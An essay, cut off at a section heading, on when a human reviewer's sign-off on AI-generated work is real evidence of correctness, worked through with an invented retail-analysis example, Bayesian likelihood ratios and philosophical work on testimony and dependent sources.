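# When a Human Reviewer's Approval of AI Work Is Evidence That the Work Is Correct

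## What does a person claim by signing off on an AI's work?

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and accepts or rejects it before other people use it. Programmers review AI-written code this way, and researchers review AI-written analyses and proofs. Accepting the work is also called signing off on it, approving it or endorsing it. People who never examine the work themselves rely on the sign-off, and they usually assume it gives them a reason to believe the work that they would otherwise lack. Sometimes it does, but even an honest and competent reviewer's sign-off can be nearly worthless as evidence. The difference matters more than it used to because of the volume of AI work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, more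 than human referees can read in any reasonable time.

In an invented example, a retailer emails a discount offer to 1,000 customers but not to another 1,000, and wants to know whether the offer raised spending over the next three months. It gives an AI system the question and the sales database. The AI writes and runs the code, then reports in two pages that customers who received the offer spent 25% more. An analyst looks the work over and clicks "Approve". Her manager, who doesn't read code, sees the approval and extends the offer to everyone. The analyst is the reviewer, and the manager is the relying reader, the third party who has to decide how far to believe work he cannot judge himself.

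Now suppose the report is wrong. The database has no row for a customer who bought nothing, so the AI's code averaged only over buyers. In the emailed group, 300 people bought, spending $50 each on average. In the other group, 400 people bought, spending $40 each on average. Buyers who got the email did spend 25% more, but across all 1,000 customers in each group, average spending was $15 in the emailed group and $16 in the other. The code runs without errors and the arithmetic is right. Whether the analyst's click should have reassured the manager depends on what the analyst meant by it.

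### Four things an approval can mean

She might have meant "I worked this out myself". In that case she did her own calculation from the database and the question, and compared the answers afterwards. She would have had to decide how to treat customers with no purchases, and would have had a decent chance of arriving at $15 and $16.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the mathematical paper as traditionally the record of an epistemic act, meaning that somebody had come to know the result by working through it. Readers could once take this for granted about authors, but they can't when an AI has generated the paper, because the finished document looks the same whether or not anyone has worked through the result. The essay also warns against assuming that nobody has, since a person may have studied an AI-generated result deeply before putting their name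 to it.

A more modest claim is "I checked these parts", and its value depends on which parts. Eigner and colleagues separate three things in any check: the claim (what the author states), the artefact (what somebody actually runs, such as a script) and the verdict (what the tool reports). An analyst who reruns the retailer's script and gets 25% again has confirmed that the verdict follows from the artefact. She has not learned whether the artefact addresses the claim, and the missing customers are a problem of that kind. Eigner and colleagues give a similar example from statistics, in which a script uses a different sample or exclusion rule from the one in the paper. Data analysis is especially prone to this problem. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) notes that the code is not what an analyst delivers and that making sense of the data is part of the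 job.

Limiting a check to certain parts can be sensible. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which a named expert checks AI-written study materials before their release. The AI draws on the course's own documents, so the expert only has to compare its output with those documents, which makes the job manageable. A "verified" label therefore means that the materials are faithful to the course documents, and an error in those documents could pass through the check.

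"I saw nothing wrong" is a still weaker claim, because it reports the reviewer's experience and leaves open how hard she looked. Our analyst could truthfully say it after four minutes with the two-page report. Accountants use a standard form of this claim when they give "limited assurance" on a company's disclosures, stating that nothing came to their attention to suggest the information isn't fairly stated. When they give "reasonable assurance", they state a positive opinion that it is. According to ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, guidance from a British accountancy body, accountants plan both kinds of engagement around the same risks and the same threshold for a serious error. For limited assurance they may draw smaller samples and test less, so they are more likely to miss an error.

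Finally, she might have meant "I accept responsibility". The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to a piece of code. A human submitter adds it, and must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. By itself, accepting responsibility settles only who will answer for a failure. It may also make the reviewer more careful, but that would need separate evidence.

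Writers on the subject often fail to separate these meanings. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that high-stakes fields need human endorsement even if AI could verify its own output perfectly. It describes the endorser as someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Those are two conditions, and many people accept responsibility without understanding the content.

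### What the manager can tell from the word "Approved"

A person who signs off on an AI's work usually claims very little. Some institutions make reviewers state which claim they are making. Linux kernel developers, for example, attach different tags to a patch (a proposed change to the code), and the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines each one. "Signed-off-by" means that the person helped to develop the patch or passed it along on its way into the kernel. "Acked-by" means that someone has at least reviewed the patch and accepts it, though possibly only the part that touches that person's own code. "Tested-by" means that the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by", the most demanding tag, means that the reviewer has carried out a technical review, has raised any concerns with the submitter, and believes the patch has no known issues that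 would count against including it, but the reviewer explicitly gives no warranty that it will work. None of these tags means that a second person solved the problem from scratch.

An ordinary approval button has none of this backing, and more careful wording doesn't always help. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes completing a verification from judging the evidence, and both from deciding to present a claim. A ticked box marked "human verification complete" can therefore mean that a researcher checked an AI-generated claim and found that it lacks support, although hardly anyone would read it that way.

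Readers may also infer approval where nobody gave it. If the analyst had only told the AI to carry on and break the figures down by region, someone who later found no objection in the log could easily take the silence for agreement. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), a study of transcripts of scholars working with AI, found that allowing an inquiry to continue was a different act from adopting an explanation. People sometimes let an account develop in order to expose its weaknesses.

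A well-known name on the cover can work as a sign-off too. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Paoli (2025) reported that the consulting firm had cited several fake studies, attributed to real researchers, in a health-care report for a Canadian provincial government. The firm's name on the cover of such a report is no evidence that anyone there looked up the references, though a reader would probably assume that someone had.

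The best evidence on how readers interpret different strengths of approval comes from auditing, where the wording is standardised and researchers can vary it. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave experienced auditors and MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, a fictional electronics company's disclosure about its water use, along with an auditor's report offering either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before continuing, so inattention can't explain much of the result. Both groups trusted the disclosure less under limited assurance, but the students trusted it significantly more than the auditors did. No such gap appeared under reasonable assurance. So the students noticed that the approval was weaker but didn't lower their trust far enough.

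Other experiments are less encouraging. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* (Low and Boo, 2012) found that readers could not tell the two levels apart unless the report contained sentences spelling out the contrast. *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level* (Dilla, Janvrin, Perkins and colleagues, 2023) tested 436 American nonprofessional investors. When the assurance report on sustainability stood by itself, they found the information more credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, which is the higher level. The three studies disagree about the direction of the effect, so it's hard to draw a single conclusion from them. The auditors' confidence in the first experiment is also only a benchmark, since nobody measured how often such disclosures are wrong. Still, the readers in these studies had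 a written explanation of what the reviewer had and hadn't done, while the retailer's manager has only a one-word approval.

### Belief on another person's word

Philosophers call what people tell one another testimony, and the manager's belief about the discount offer is based on it. A click can count as testimony under Jennifer Lackey's definition, one of several set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. On her definition, an act of communication is testimony for the hearer if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended. C. A. J. Coady's stricter 1992 definition requires, among other things, that the statement actually be evidence for what the speaker states. Critics object that a wildly unreliable speaker still testifies, just badly. The critics' usage is more useful for sign-offs because it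 allows an approval to be testimony without being evidence.

Reductionists, who trace their view back to David Hume, hold that a person may believe what a speaker says only if they have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest in the end on more testimony. "Global" reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while "local" reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The manager would have some local reasons if he had seen the analyst's earlier approvals prove correct once the sales figures came in. *The Epistemology of Testimony* states the minimum requirement more loosely, as grounds independent of the particular piece of testimony in question. A colleague's recommendation of the analyst might meet that requirement.

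Reductionism requires a hearer to have positive reasons to trust a speaker, mainly to guard against gullibility. Without this requirement, a person could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt him. The main objection is that the requirement rules out too much. Hardly anyone has personally confirmed enough history or medicine to establish that people generally tell the truth about them, and checking one speaker against another is circular because it still relies on what people say. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer, even with almost no evidence that it is right.

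Anti-reductionists (also called "non-reductionists") such as Coady therefore grant the hearer a default entitlement to believe what others say. Tyler Burge's "Acceptance Principle" entitles a person to accept as true anything that is presented as true and that he can understand, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information that they are reliable. In *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, Mayo-Wilson (2013) treats the rival positions as rules for changing one's beliefs and suggests that part of the dispute arises because trusting by default works in some settings and fails in others. On this view, it is partly an empirical question whether trusting by default works in an office where people approve work by clicking a button.

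The manager doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this debate. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes a listener who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some justification for believing the descriptions, whether from a default entitlement or from past experience of people. He loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and isn't facing the road. A reductionist will say that he has lost his reason to think the speaker reliable, and an anti-reductionist will say that he has acquired a defeater, a reason strong enough to cancel the default. They reach the same verdict because both consider whether the speaker had access to the truth.

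Reviewers of AI work are often partly blindfolded. If the analyst received only the two-page report, she could see that $50 is 25% more than $40, but not that the code had left out 1,300 people. Her approval would then be evidence that the percentage is right, but not evidence on the question the manager cares about. A reviewer who can see everything may still lack the expertise to judge it. In Goldman's other example, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and it matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child.

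### Does the approval add anything?

A small change to Goldman's story shows a difficulty peculiar to AI. Suppose the blindfolded man has an earpiece, and a friend who can see the road tells him about each car. His descriptions may now be excellent. A listener who knows about the earpiece has good reason to believe them, but only because of the friend, and a listener who can already hear the friend learns nothing from the repetition. An analyst who approves the report because the AI is usually right is in the blindfolded man's position. The manager already knows that the AI produced the work, and he needs to know whether her sign-off adds any evidence that it is correct.

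An analyst's record of approvals can look good even when her manager learns nothing from them. If the AI gets 95 analyses in 100 right and she approves all of them, then 95% of the analyses she approves are correct, the same percentage as before she reviewed them.

A better measure is her catch rate, the share of the AI's actual errors that she rejects. If 20 of the AI's analyses in a year were wrong and she rejected 15, her catch rate is 75%, and her false approval rate, the share of errors she approved, is 25%. The analyst who approves everything has a catch rate of zero. A high catch rate isn't enough, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. She must also approve correct work more readily than wrong work, a comparison statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. The catch rate is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the errors she missed.

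Automation bias can lower it. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine didn't flag. The analyst might notice that fewer people bought anything in the emailed group, but disregard this because the report is confidently worded. Or she might never think about the absent customers because nothing warned her about them.

The remaining term is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one judgement does not help to predict the other. The truth has to be fixed because, as Goldman notes, following Richard Jeffrey, two sources that are even slightly reliable will not be independent in the plain sense, since both tend to follow the facts and so tend to agree. To test for conditional independence, one could collect only the cases in which an offer really failed to raise spending. If the analyst, working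 alone, wrongly finds an increase more often in the cases where the AI also wrongly found one, their judgements are not conditionally independent. The retailer's database could easily produce that pattern, because its missing rows can mislead anybody who computes an average in a hurry. An analyst who made that mistake could still sincerely tell the manager that she had worked out the answer herself.

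## How much should a sign-off raise a reader's confidence?

Before the analyst says anything, the manager already has some confidence in the AI's report. Suppose that 90% of the AI's past analyses were right, and that he has no reason to think this one better or worse than the rest. His confidence is then 90%, which a bookmaker would express as odds of 9 to 1 that the report is correct. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives his new odds once he learns that she approved it:

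$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

He multiplies his old odds by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. This is the share of the AI's correct work that the analyst approves, divided by her false approval rate.

Suppose the reviewer actually checks the work, and approves 95% of correct analyses and 20% of wrong ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that an analysis is correct by 95/20, or 4.75. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 42.75 to 1, and the manager's confidence rises from 90% to about 97.7%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 analyses, 900 are correct and she approves 855 of them. The other 100 are wrong and she approves 20. Of the 875 she approves, 855 are correct.

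Now suppose she is busy, so she checks one analysis in four with the same care and approves the other three unchecked. She approves nearly all the correct work (98.75%), but she also approves 80% of the wrong work, because she never checks three quarters of it and misses a fifth of the rest. The ratio drops to about 1.23, and an approval raises the manager's confidence from 90% to only about 91.7%. If she approves everything unchecked, the ratio is exactly 1 and his confidence stays at 90%.

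Both rates in the ratio have to describe how the reviewer treats this AI's work. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same equation for automated checkers by assuming that the checker's errors are independent of the errors in the work. Measuring both rates on the AI's own output makes that assumption unnecessary, because any tendency of the reviewer to share the AI's mistakes will already show up as a higher false approval rate.

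Her general record is a poor substitute. The analyst who approves everything is right 90% of the time only because the AI is. A manager who treated her as an independent judge with 90% accuracy would count the AI's record twice. He would multiply his odds by another 9, reach 81 to 1, and feel almost 99% sure. This mistake is easy to make. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) report in *The problem of dependency* that lay reasoners fail to appreciate how redundant two sources are when both draw on the same evidence.

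### Goldman's proof

Goldman proved the general point in 2001, while asking whether a layperson should side with the larger camp when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, so a rule that gives some weight to every reliable person would let a big enough following outvote anyone. Goldman thought this was absurd and used Bayes' rule to show why.

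His proof carries over directly to a reviewer. Let C mean that a claim is correct, A that the AI asserts it, and R that the reviewer endorses it. A reader who hears only from the AI should multiply his odds by P(A | C) / P(A | not C). A reader who hears from both should use the probability that both of them back the claim:

$$\frac{P(A\ \text{and}\ R\mid C)}{P(A\ \text{and}\ R\mid \text{not }C)}$$

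The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first. So the fraction splits in two:

$$\frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(A\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A\ \text{and}\ C)}{P(R\mid A\ \text{and not }C)}$$

The left-hand factor is what the reader had already learned from the AI. In the retailer's case, the manager's starting figure of 90% includes it. Everything the reviewer adds is in the right-hand factor, which is the likelihood ratio from the worked example. A blind follower endorses whatever the AI asserts, true or false, so the top and bottom of that ratio are both 1, and the sign-off adds nothing to what the reader had learned from the AI.

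The top and bottom of the ratio cancel whenever they are equal, even if neither is 1, and this gives Goldman his stronger result. Someone who agrees with a source only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds no further evidence if they agree with its true claims and its false claims at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

A strict reviewer's approval is evidence that work is correct only if she rejects wrong work at a higher rate than correct work. Suppose an analyst approves 40% of the AI's analyses whether or not they are correct, perhaps because she follows a private rule about formatting or rejects reports when she is in a bad mood. If 900 of 1,000 analyses are correct, she would approve 360 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so 90% of her approvals would be correct, the same share as before she looked. The manager would learn nothing from her 600 rejections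 either, since 540 of them, also 90%, would be of correct work.

So for Goldman, a reviewer's approval adds evidence only if the reviewer is more likely to endorse the AI's claim when it is true than when it is false. He describes such a reviewer as at least partly conditionally independent of the source, and he doesn't require full conditional independence. Most replies to Goldman concern followers who use some judgement of their own. Coady rejects Goldman's proof in *When experts disagree*. Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, which is that a follower may be a good judge of whom to follow.

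The condition also requires the relying reader to be justified in believing that the reviewer can tell true claims from false ones, which matters a good deal to the manager. Goldman says that a novice can't take this for granted. He says the reader would be justified if they had reason to think that the reviewer reached her view in a way that would have led her to notice a falsehood that the source missed. He describes two such ways.

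She might have reached her belief without going through the source, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. For the analyst, that would mean calculating the effect of the discount offer from the database herself. Or she might have started from the source's reasons and examined them critically. In Goldman's version, the second person listens to the first one's reasons, thinks of possible objections that the first never considered, and agrees only after finding that they fail. The analyst could do this by reading the AI's code and asking what would make the 25% misleading even though the code runs. One obvious possibility is that some customers are absent. If she counted the rows, she would find 700 people instead of 2,000, and she wouldn't approve. If the code had counted the absent customers as spending nothing, she would have raised the same objection, seen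 that it failed, and approved, and her approval should then raise a reader's confidence.

Neither way guarantees that the condition holds, because an analyst who works alone can still make the AI's mistake.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, makes a related criticism of a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén. Dellsén compared two groups of experts, one more independent than the other, and concluded that a hypothesis is more likely to be true when the more independent group agrees on it. The proof assumes that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true. But experts who depend on one another agree more often in general, so the assumption implies that all their extra agreement occurs when the hypothesis is false. If one assumes instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is false, the result reverses.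 The algebra is valid under both assumptions, and choosing between them requires knowing how the experts reason.

Wright suggests that agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree could have raised different criticisms. Ten identical experts who decide separately are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. So the manager wants to hear that the analyst did the work without looking at the AI's answer, but he also needs some reason to think the analyst notices things the AI overlooks.

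### Approval rates and rejections

Managers can usually see how often a reviewer approves, but that rate doesn't show how much an approval should raise their confidence. The analyst who checks everything approves 875 analyses in 1,000, and so does someone who approves seven out of every eight without reading them. The analyst's approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, while the other reviewer's has a ratio of 1. A higher approval rate needn't mean less care, either. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the analyst would approve about 94% of its work while checking it just as carefully.

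The approval rate becomes useful if the manager knows from another source how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is wrong 10% of the time and the analyst approves 99% of its analyses. Out of 1,000 analyses, she rejects 10, so she catches at most 10 of the 100 errors. At least 90 of the 990 analyses she approves are therefore wrong, and the manager can be at most about 91% confident in her approved work.

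Rejections behave differently from approvals, as the worked example shows. All the figures below assume the AI is right 90% of the time.

| How the analyst reviews | Share of all work approved | Confidence after an approval | Confidence after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 87.5% | 97.7% | 36% |
| Checks one item in four | 96.9% | 91.7% | 36% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 90% | never rejects |
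| Approves 40%, regardless of quality | 40% | 90% | 90% |

The analyst who checks one item in four gives approvals that are nearly worthless, but her rejections are as informative as those of the analyst who checks everything, because she rejects only work she has checked. Each analyst is 16 times as likely to reject a wrong piece of work as a correct one. But the less thorough analyst approves some work after checking it and some without checking, and the manager can't tell which is which. He should therefore take her rejections very seriously and give her approvals little weight.

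Real reviewers show the same imbalance. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some with errors planted by the researchers. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they let through 56% of the errors and 90% of the correct ratings. That gives an approval a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If an AI is right 90% of the time, such an approval would raise a reader's confidence from 90% to about 93.5%, and a rejection would lower it to about 67%.

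The yes-or-no figures leave out detail, because the experts scored their agreement on a scale. The 44% is the share of planted errors that received a low score. Across the whole scale, a planted error scored lower than a correct rating 77% of the time. A reader who could see the scores would therefore learn more than one who sees only "approved".

### Whose errors should the ratio count?

The errors in *EduPanel* were planted, which is a reason for caution about the 1.6. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper about automated checkers, argues that a checker's false approval rate depends partly on the system it reviews, because some errors are easy to catch, others almost always get through, and the rate varies with how often the system makes each kind. A checker that is excellent on errors in general can still be poor on the ones that system tends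 to make. The paper therefore insists on measuring the rate with the system's own mistakes, not with artificial errors or errors borrowed from other systems.

In the worked example, suppose the analyst approves 5% of reports with a broken calculation and 80% of reports where a sound calculation answers the wrong question, as with the missing customers. If four fifths of the AI's errors are broken calculations, her false approval rate is 20%, as before. Then the retailer buys a better AI that rarely gets a calculation wrong, and broken calculations now make up only a fifth of its errors. Her false approval rate rises to 65%, although she works exactly as before, and the ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.5.

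The new AI presumably makes fewer errors, so the manager may well start out more than 90% confident. But he has lost most of the extra assurance that her approval used to give him. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites evidence that stronger models make errors that are systematically harder to detect. One has to measure how far people and AI systems miss the same errors in practice.

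### When the reader doesn't know how the reviewer works

These examples have assumed that the manager knows his analyst's two rates. More often, he would think that she probably checks the work but not be certain. Bovens and Hartmann modeled this kind of doubt in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). They wrote about scientific instruments, but philosophers and psychologists have since applied their approach to human witnesses.

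The model treats a source as one of two extreme types. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. The person who hears the report doesn't know which type they are dealing with, and gives probability *r* to the reliable one. If *h* is their confidence in the claim beforehand, then in the simplest case their confidence after a positive report should be:

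$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{h\,\bigl(r+a(1-r)\bigr)}{h\,r+a(1-r)}$$

An analyst who approves everything unread is a randomizer with *a* equal to 1. If *h* is 0.9 and the manager thinks she is equally likely to be that or a perfect checker, *r* is 0.5 and her approval raises his confidence to about 94.7%. If the alternative to checking were a coin flip, *a* would be 0.5 and his confidence could rise to about 96.4%. An approval is stronger evidence when a reviewer who doesn't check is less likely to give one.

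These figures are too high for a real checker, who makes mistakes. With the analyst who approves 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, 94.7% falls to 93.6%. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, concede that real sources don't usually answer at random, but defend the model as the least that someone can assume about a source when they know almost nothing about how it works. A more worrying assumption, at least for reviews of AI work, is that the source's reliability is unrelated to whether the claim is true. An unusually difficult analysis could easily cause both the AI and the analyst to get it wrong.

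Bovens and Hartmann's full model also covers partial checks. It separates the hypothesis from a "test consequence", which is more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true, and the instrument reports only on the consequence. Suppose the analyst only reruns the AI's script to see whether it gives 25% again. If the report is correct, the figure will certainly reappear. If the report is wrong, the figure might still reappear 95% of the time, because rerunning the script repeats most of the AI's mistakes. Even if the manager is certain that she ran the script and honestly reported a match, his confidence should rise only from 90% to about 90.5%. How much it rises depends on how well the test detects errors, as well as on how trustworthy the reviewer is.

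### What an approval says about the reviewer

In this model, a reviewer's verdict also changes how much the reader should trust the reviewer. If she may be approving by default, each approval should lower that trust. A perfect checker had a 90% chance of approving the discount report, because she would approve it only if it was correct, whereas someone who approves everything was certain to approve it. The manager's trust that she is a checker should therefore fall from 50% to about 47% after one approval, and to about 26% after ten in a row. The next approval will then raise his confidence in the work only to about 92.4%. One rejection would raise his trust in her to 100%, because a person who approves everything never rejects.

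People seem to do something like this when they judge witnesses, but their assumptions may not fit the case. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) gave 100 people a story in which an economist was certain that the stock market would crash within six months. Participants had thought a crash fairly unlikely. After hearing the prediction, they thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less. Their trust recovered as other economists made the same prediction. In another story, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already expected, and trust in the first biologist rose a little as the others agreed.

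That is reasonable if an unreliable biologist might have said anything. In Bovens and Hartmann's formula, trust rises after a positive report when *h* is greater than *a* and falls when it is smaller. If a reviewer may be approving everything, *a* is close to 1, so trust should fall after an approval. A manager who reacts as the participants did would instead trust his analyst more each time the analyst told him what he already expected.

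Ten straight approvals might also mean that the AI has improved. If it is now right 99% of the time, a perfect checker would very probably have approved all ten analyses, so the run is almost no evidence of which type the analyst is. A manager who is unsure about both the AI and the analyst can't resolve this by watching more approvals come in. Merdes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about these models in general, after comparing Bovens and Hartmann's with a rival by Erik Olsson that allows for every degree of reliability and even for sources that systematically lie. Based on simulations, they argue that neither model solves the "bootstrapping" problem of how trust in testimony gets started. The manager needs information other than the approvals, such as sales figures that later show whether an analysis was right.

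The manager could also ask the analyst for something harder to produce without doing the work, such as her own estimate of the effect before she sees the AI's. If she hadn't looked at the data, she would have to guess, and might match the AI's figure one time in a hundred. That makes *a* equal to 0.01, and a match would raise the manager's confidence above 99.8%, even if he still thinks there is only a 50% chance she did the work. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, explains why he shouldn't be suspicious that she landed on one exact number out of so many. When a report is improbable only because it is specific, like a report of the winning number in a fair lottery, the improbability doesn't count against the witness.

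However, the one-in-a-hundred figure is plausible only for wild guesses. An analyst who hurried through the retailer's database would be quite likely to get 25% too.

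## Can a reviewer who partly relies on the AI still add evidence?

Most reviewers read the AI's report without first working out their own figure, so their conclusions partly depend on it. Goldman's proof can still apply to them, because it requires only that a reviewer be more likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false. Some philosophers think even this requirement is too strong, and that a person who simply takes an expert's word can give everyone else a new reason to believe what the expert said.

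### Good judges of forecasters

David Coady made this objection in 2006, using the weather as an example. A meteorologist forecasts a cold day, and several sensible people who know her record repeat the forecast. They would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so Goldman would class them as non-discriminating reflectors. But as Alves and Posselt explain the argument, people who can't forecast the weather may still be good at picking forecasters. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. In technical terms, he objects that Goldman keeps the probabilities fixed as the newcomer learns the followers' opinions. Those probabilities measure what it is rational for the newcomer to believe, and his trust in the meteorologist ought to rise as he learns who else trusts her.

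Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Many of the scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet may depend on a few colleagues for their view, but they know who in their field is competent. Alexandra thinks a layperson could reasonably side with these scientists even if most of the dissenters had studied the evidence for themselves.

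The argument can work for a reviewer too. Suppose the retailer's manager has no record of the AI's past work. He thinks it is equally likely to be a good system that gets 95% of analyses right or a poor one that gets 70% right, so he is 82.5% confident in the discount report. The analyst never checks individual reports, but she knows AI systems well. She would adopt 90% of good systems but only 20% of poor ones, and she approves every report from a system she has adopted. Her approval should raise the manager's confidence in the report to about 90.5%.

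Goldman could accept this result. A correct report is more likely to have come from a good system, so from the manager's point of view the analyst is about twice as likely to approve a correct report as a wrong one. She meets Goldman's condition without reading the report. But the effect depends on the manager not knowing how reliable the system is. If he already knows that it is right 95% of the time, his confidence in the report stays at 95% after she approves it.

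### Relying on someone critically

Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues against the principle that once you have taken one epistemic peer's opinion into account, another peer's opinion that depends completely on it gives you no further support. Epistemic peers are people with similar evidence and similar ability to judge it. Lackey replies that a person can rely on a source non-autonomously, by repeating it uncritically, or autonomously, by judging whether it is reliable, watching for signs that it has gone wrong, and comparing its claims with what she already knows.

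Alves and Posselt illustrate this with food analysts. A diner with coeliac disease falls ill after eating a pizza. Catarina tests the pizza and reports traces of gluten, while Daniel tests it and reports none. Abigail wasn't there, but she sides with Catarina because she knows Catarina's work. Lackey would say that Abigail's belief adds support even though it rests entirely on Catarina's word, because Abigail would have hesitated if Catarina had a poor record or if the result had clashed with what Abigail knows about testing food. A parrot's agreement would add nothing, but Lackey thinks we can explain that without a principle about dependence, since parrots don't form their beliefs rationally and so don't count as peers.

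An analyst can easily rely on an AI autonomously in this sense. She might remember that earlier email offers raised spending by between 5% and 30%, so she approves a figure of 25% but would have sent back 250%. Her approval is decent evidence that nobody misplaced a decimal point. It is hardly any evidence against the AI's actual mistake, because leaving out the customers who bought nothing produced a plausible number. The manager needs to know which mistakes the analyst's thinking would have caught, as well as whether she thought about the figure at all.

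### Could the manager have predicted the approval?

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), defends the principle Lackey attacks, which the philosopher Adam Elga had called "completely uncontroversial". Barnett begins with a student who cheats in a logic exam by peeking at the answers of three classmates, all about equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad the opposite. The student would normally side with the majority, but he saw Chad copy from Beth.

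Lackey can say that a blind copier isn't Beth's peer, but Barnett points out that this depends on what "peer" means. Chad is less rational than Beth but exactly as accurate, because he copies her answers. A manager who judges an analyst by how often her approved work turns out to be right is measuring accuracy, so he can't dismiss a copier as substandard. He needs a principle about dependence to explain why the copier adds nothing.

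Barnett's other main case is about telling a chicken's sex. Dawn goes by how the bird moves its head, and millions of other people go by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken female, and the others judge it male. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. Without Dawn, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether he had heard from one strut-watcher or all of them. This is true even though nobody copied anyone else and everyone reasoned sensibly. In the same way, a hundred careful analysts who each averaged the spending column in the retailer's database would all get 25%. A manager who knew they would all use that method should be no more confident after hearing from the hundredth than after the first.

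Barnett therefore defines dependence by what an onlooker could have expected. Chad's belief depends completely on Beth's if an onlooker who ignored Chad's actual conclusion could be certain, given Beth's answer, that he would reach his. Their two opinions together then provide only as much evidence as Beth's alone.

Even if Chad checks each answer he steals, Barnett counts his agreement as worthless if we know that he never changes any. The same applies to a reviewer who always approves. She may spend an hour on every report and write thoughtful comments, but a manager who knows her habits already knows she will approve before she opens the file. A new manager who hasn't noticed the pattern can't be certain that she will approve, and might reasonably give her approval some weight until he looks at her record.

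Now suppose Chad has a 50% chance of finding a mistake when there is one. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never rejects a correct answer, their agreement raises an onlooker's confidence from 83% to about 91%. If Chad were as good as Beth and solved the problem independently, their agreement would raise it to about 96%.

The same reviewer's approvals can also differ in how much evidence they add. Barnett imagines that Beth writes her confidence next to each answer. Chad copies her when she is most confident and otherwise works through the problem himself, so his agreement adds evidence only about the answers she was less sure of. Many reviewers of AI work probably do the same, approving confident reports without checking them and working through the hesitant ones, so their approvals don't protect against an AI that is confidently wrong.

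Agreement can also fail to add evidence when it is unpredictable. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answer is unpredictable and right more often than not, but someone who has seen Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. In another case, Dawn asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already has the three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, if an analyst put the retailer's question to three other AI systems and sided with the majority, the analyst's answer would be useful only to a manager who hadn't seen those systems' answers.

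The manager therefore has to ask why the analyst might have disagreed. In Barnett's example, Chad agrees with Beth because she gave him an argument, which puts him in roughly the same position as a reviewer who has read the AI's explanation. An onlooker should compare how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from Beth with how likely he was to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have agreed either way, his agreement adds little. Likewise, if the AI's two pages convince the analyst, her agreement is evidence for the manager only to the extent that two pages of bad analysis would not have convinced her.

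### Does thinking for oneself make agreement more reliable?

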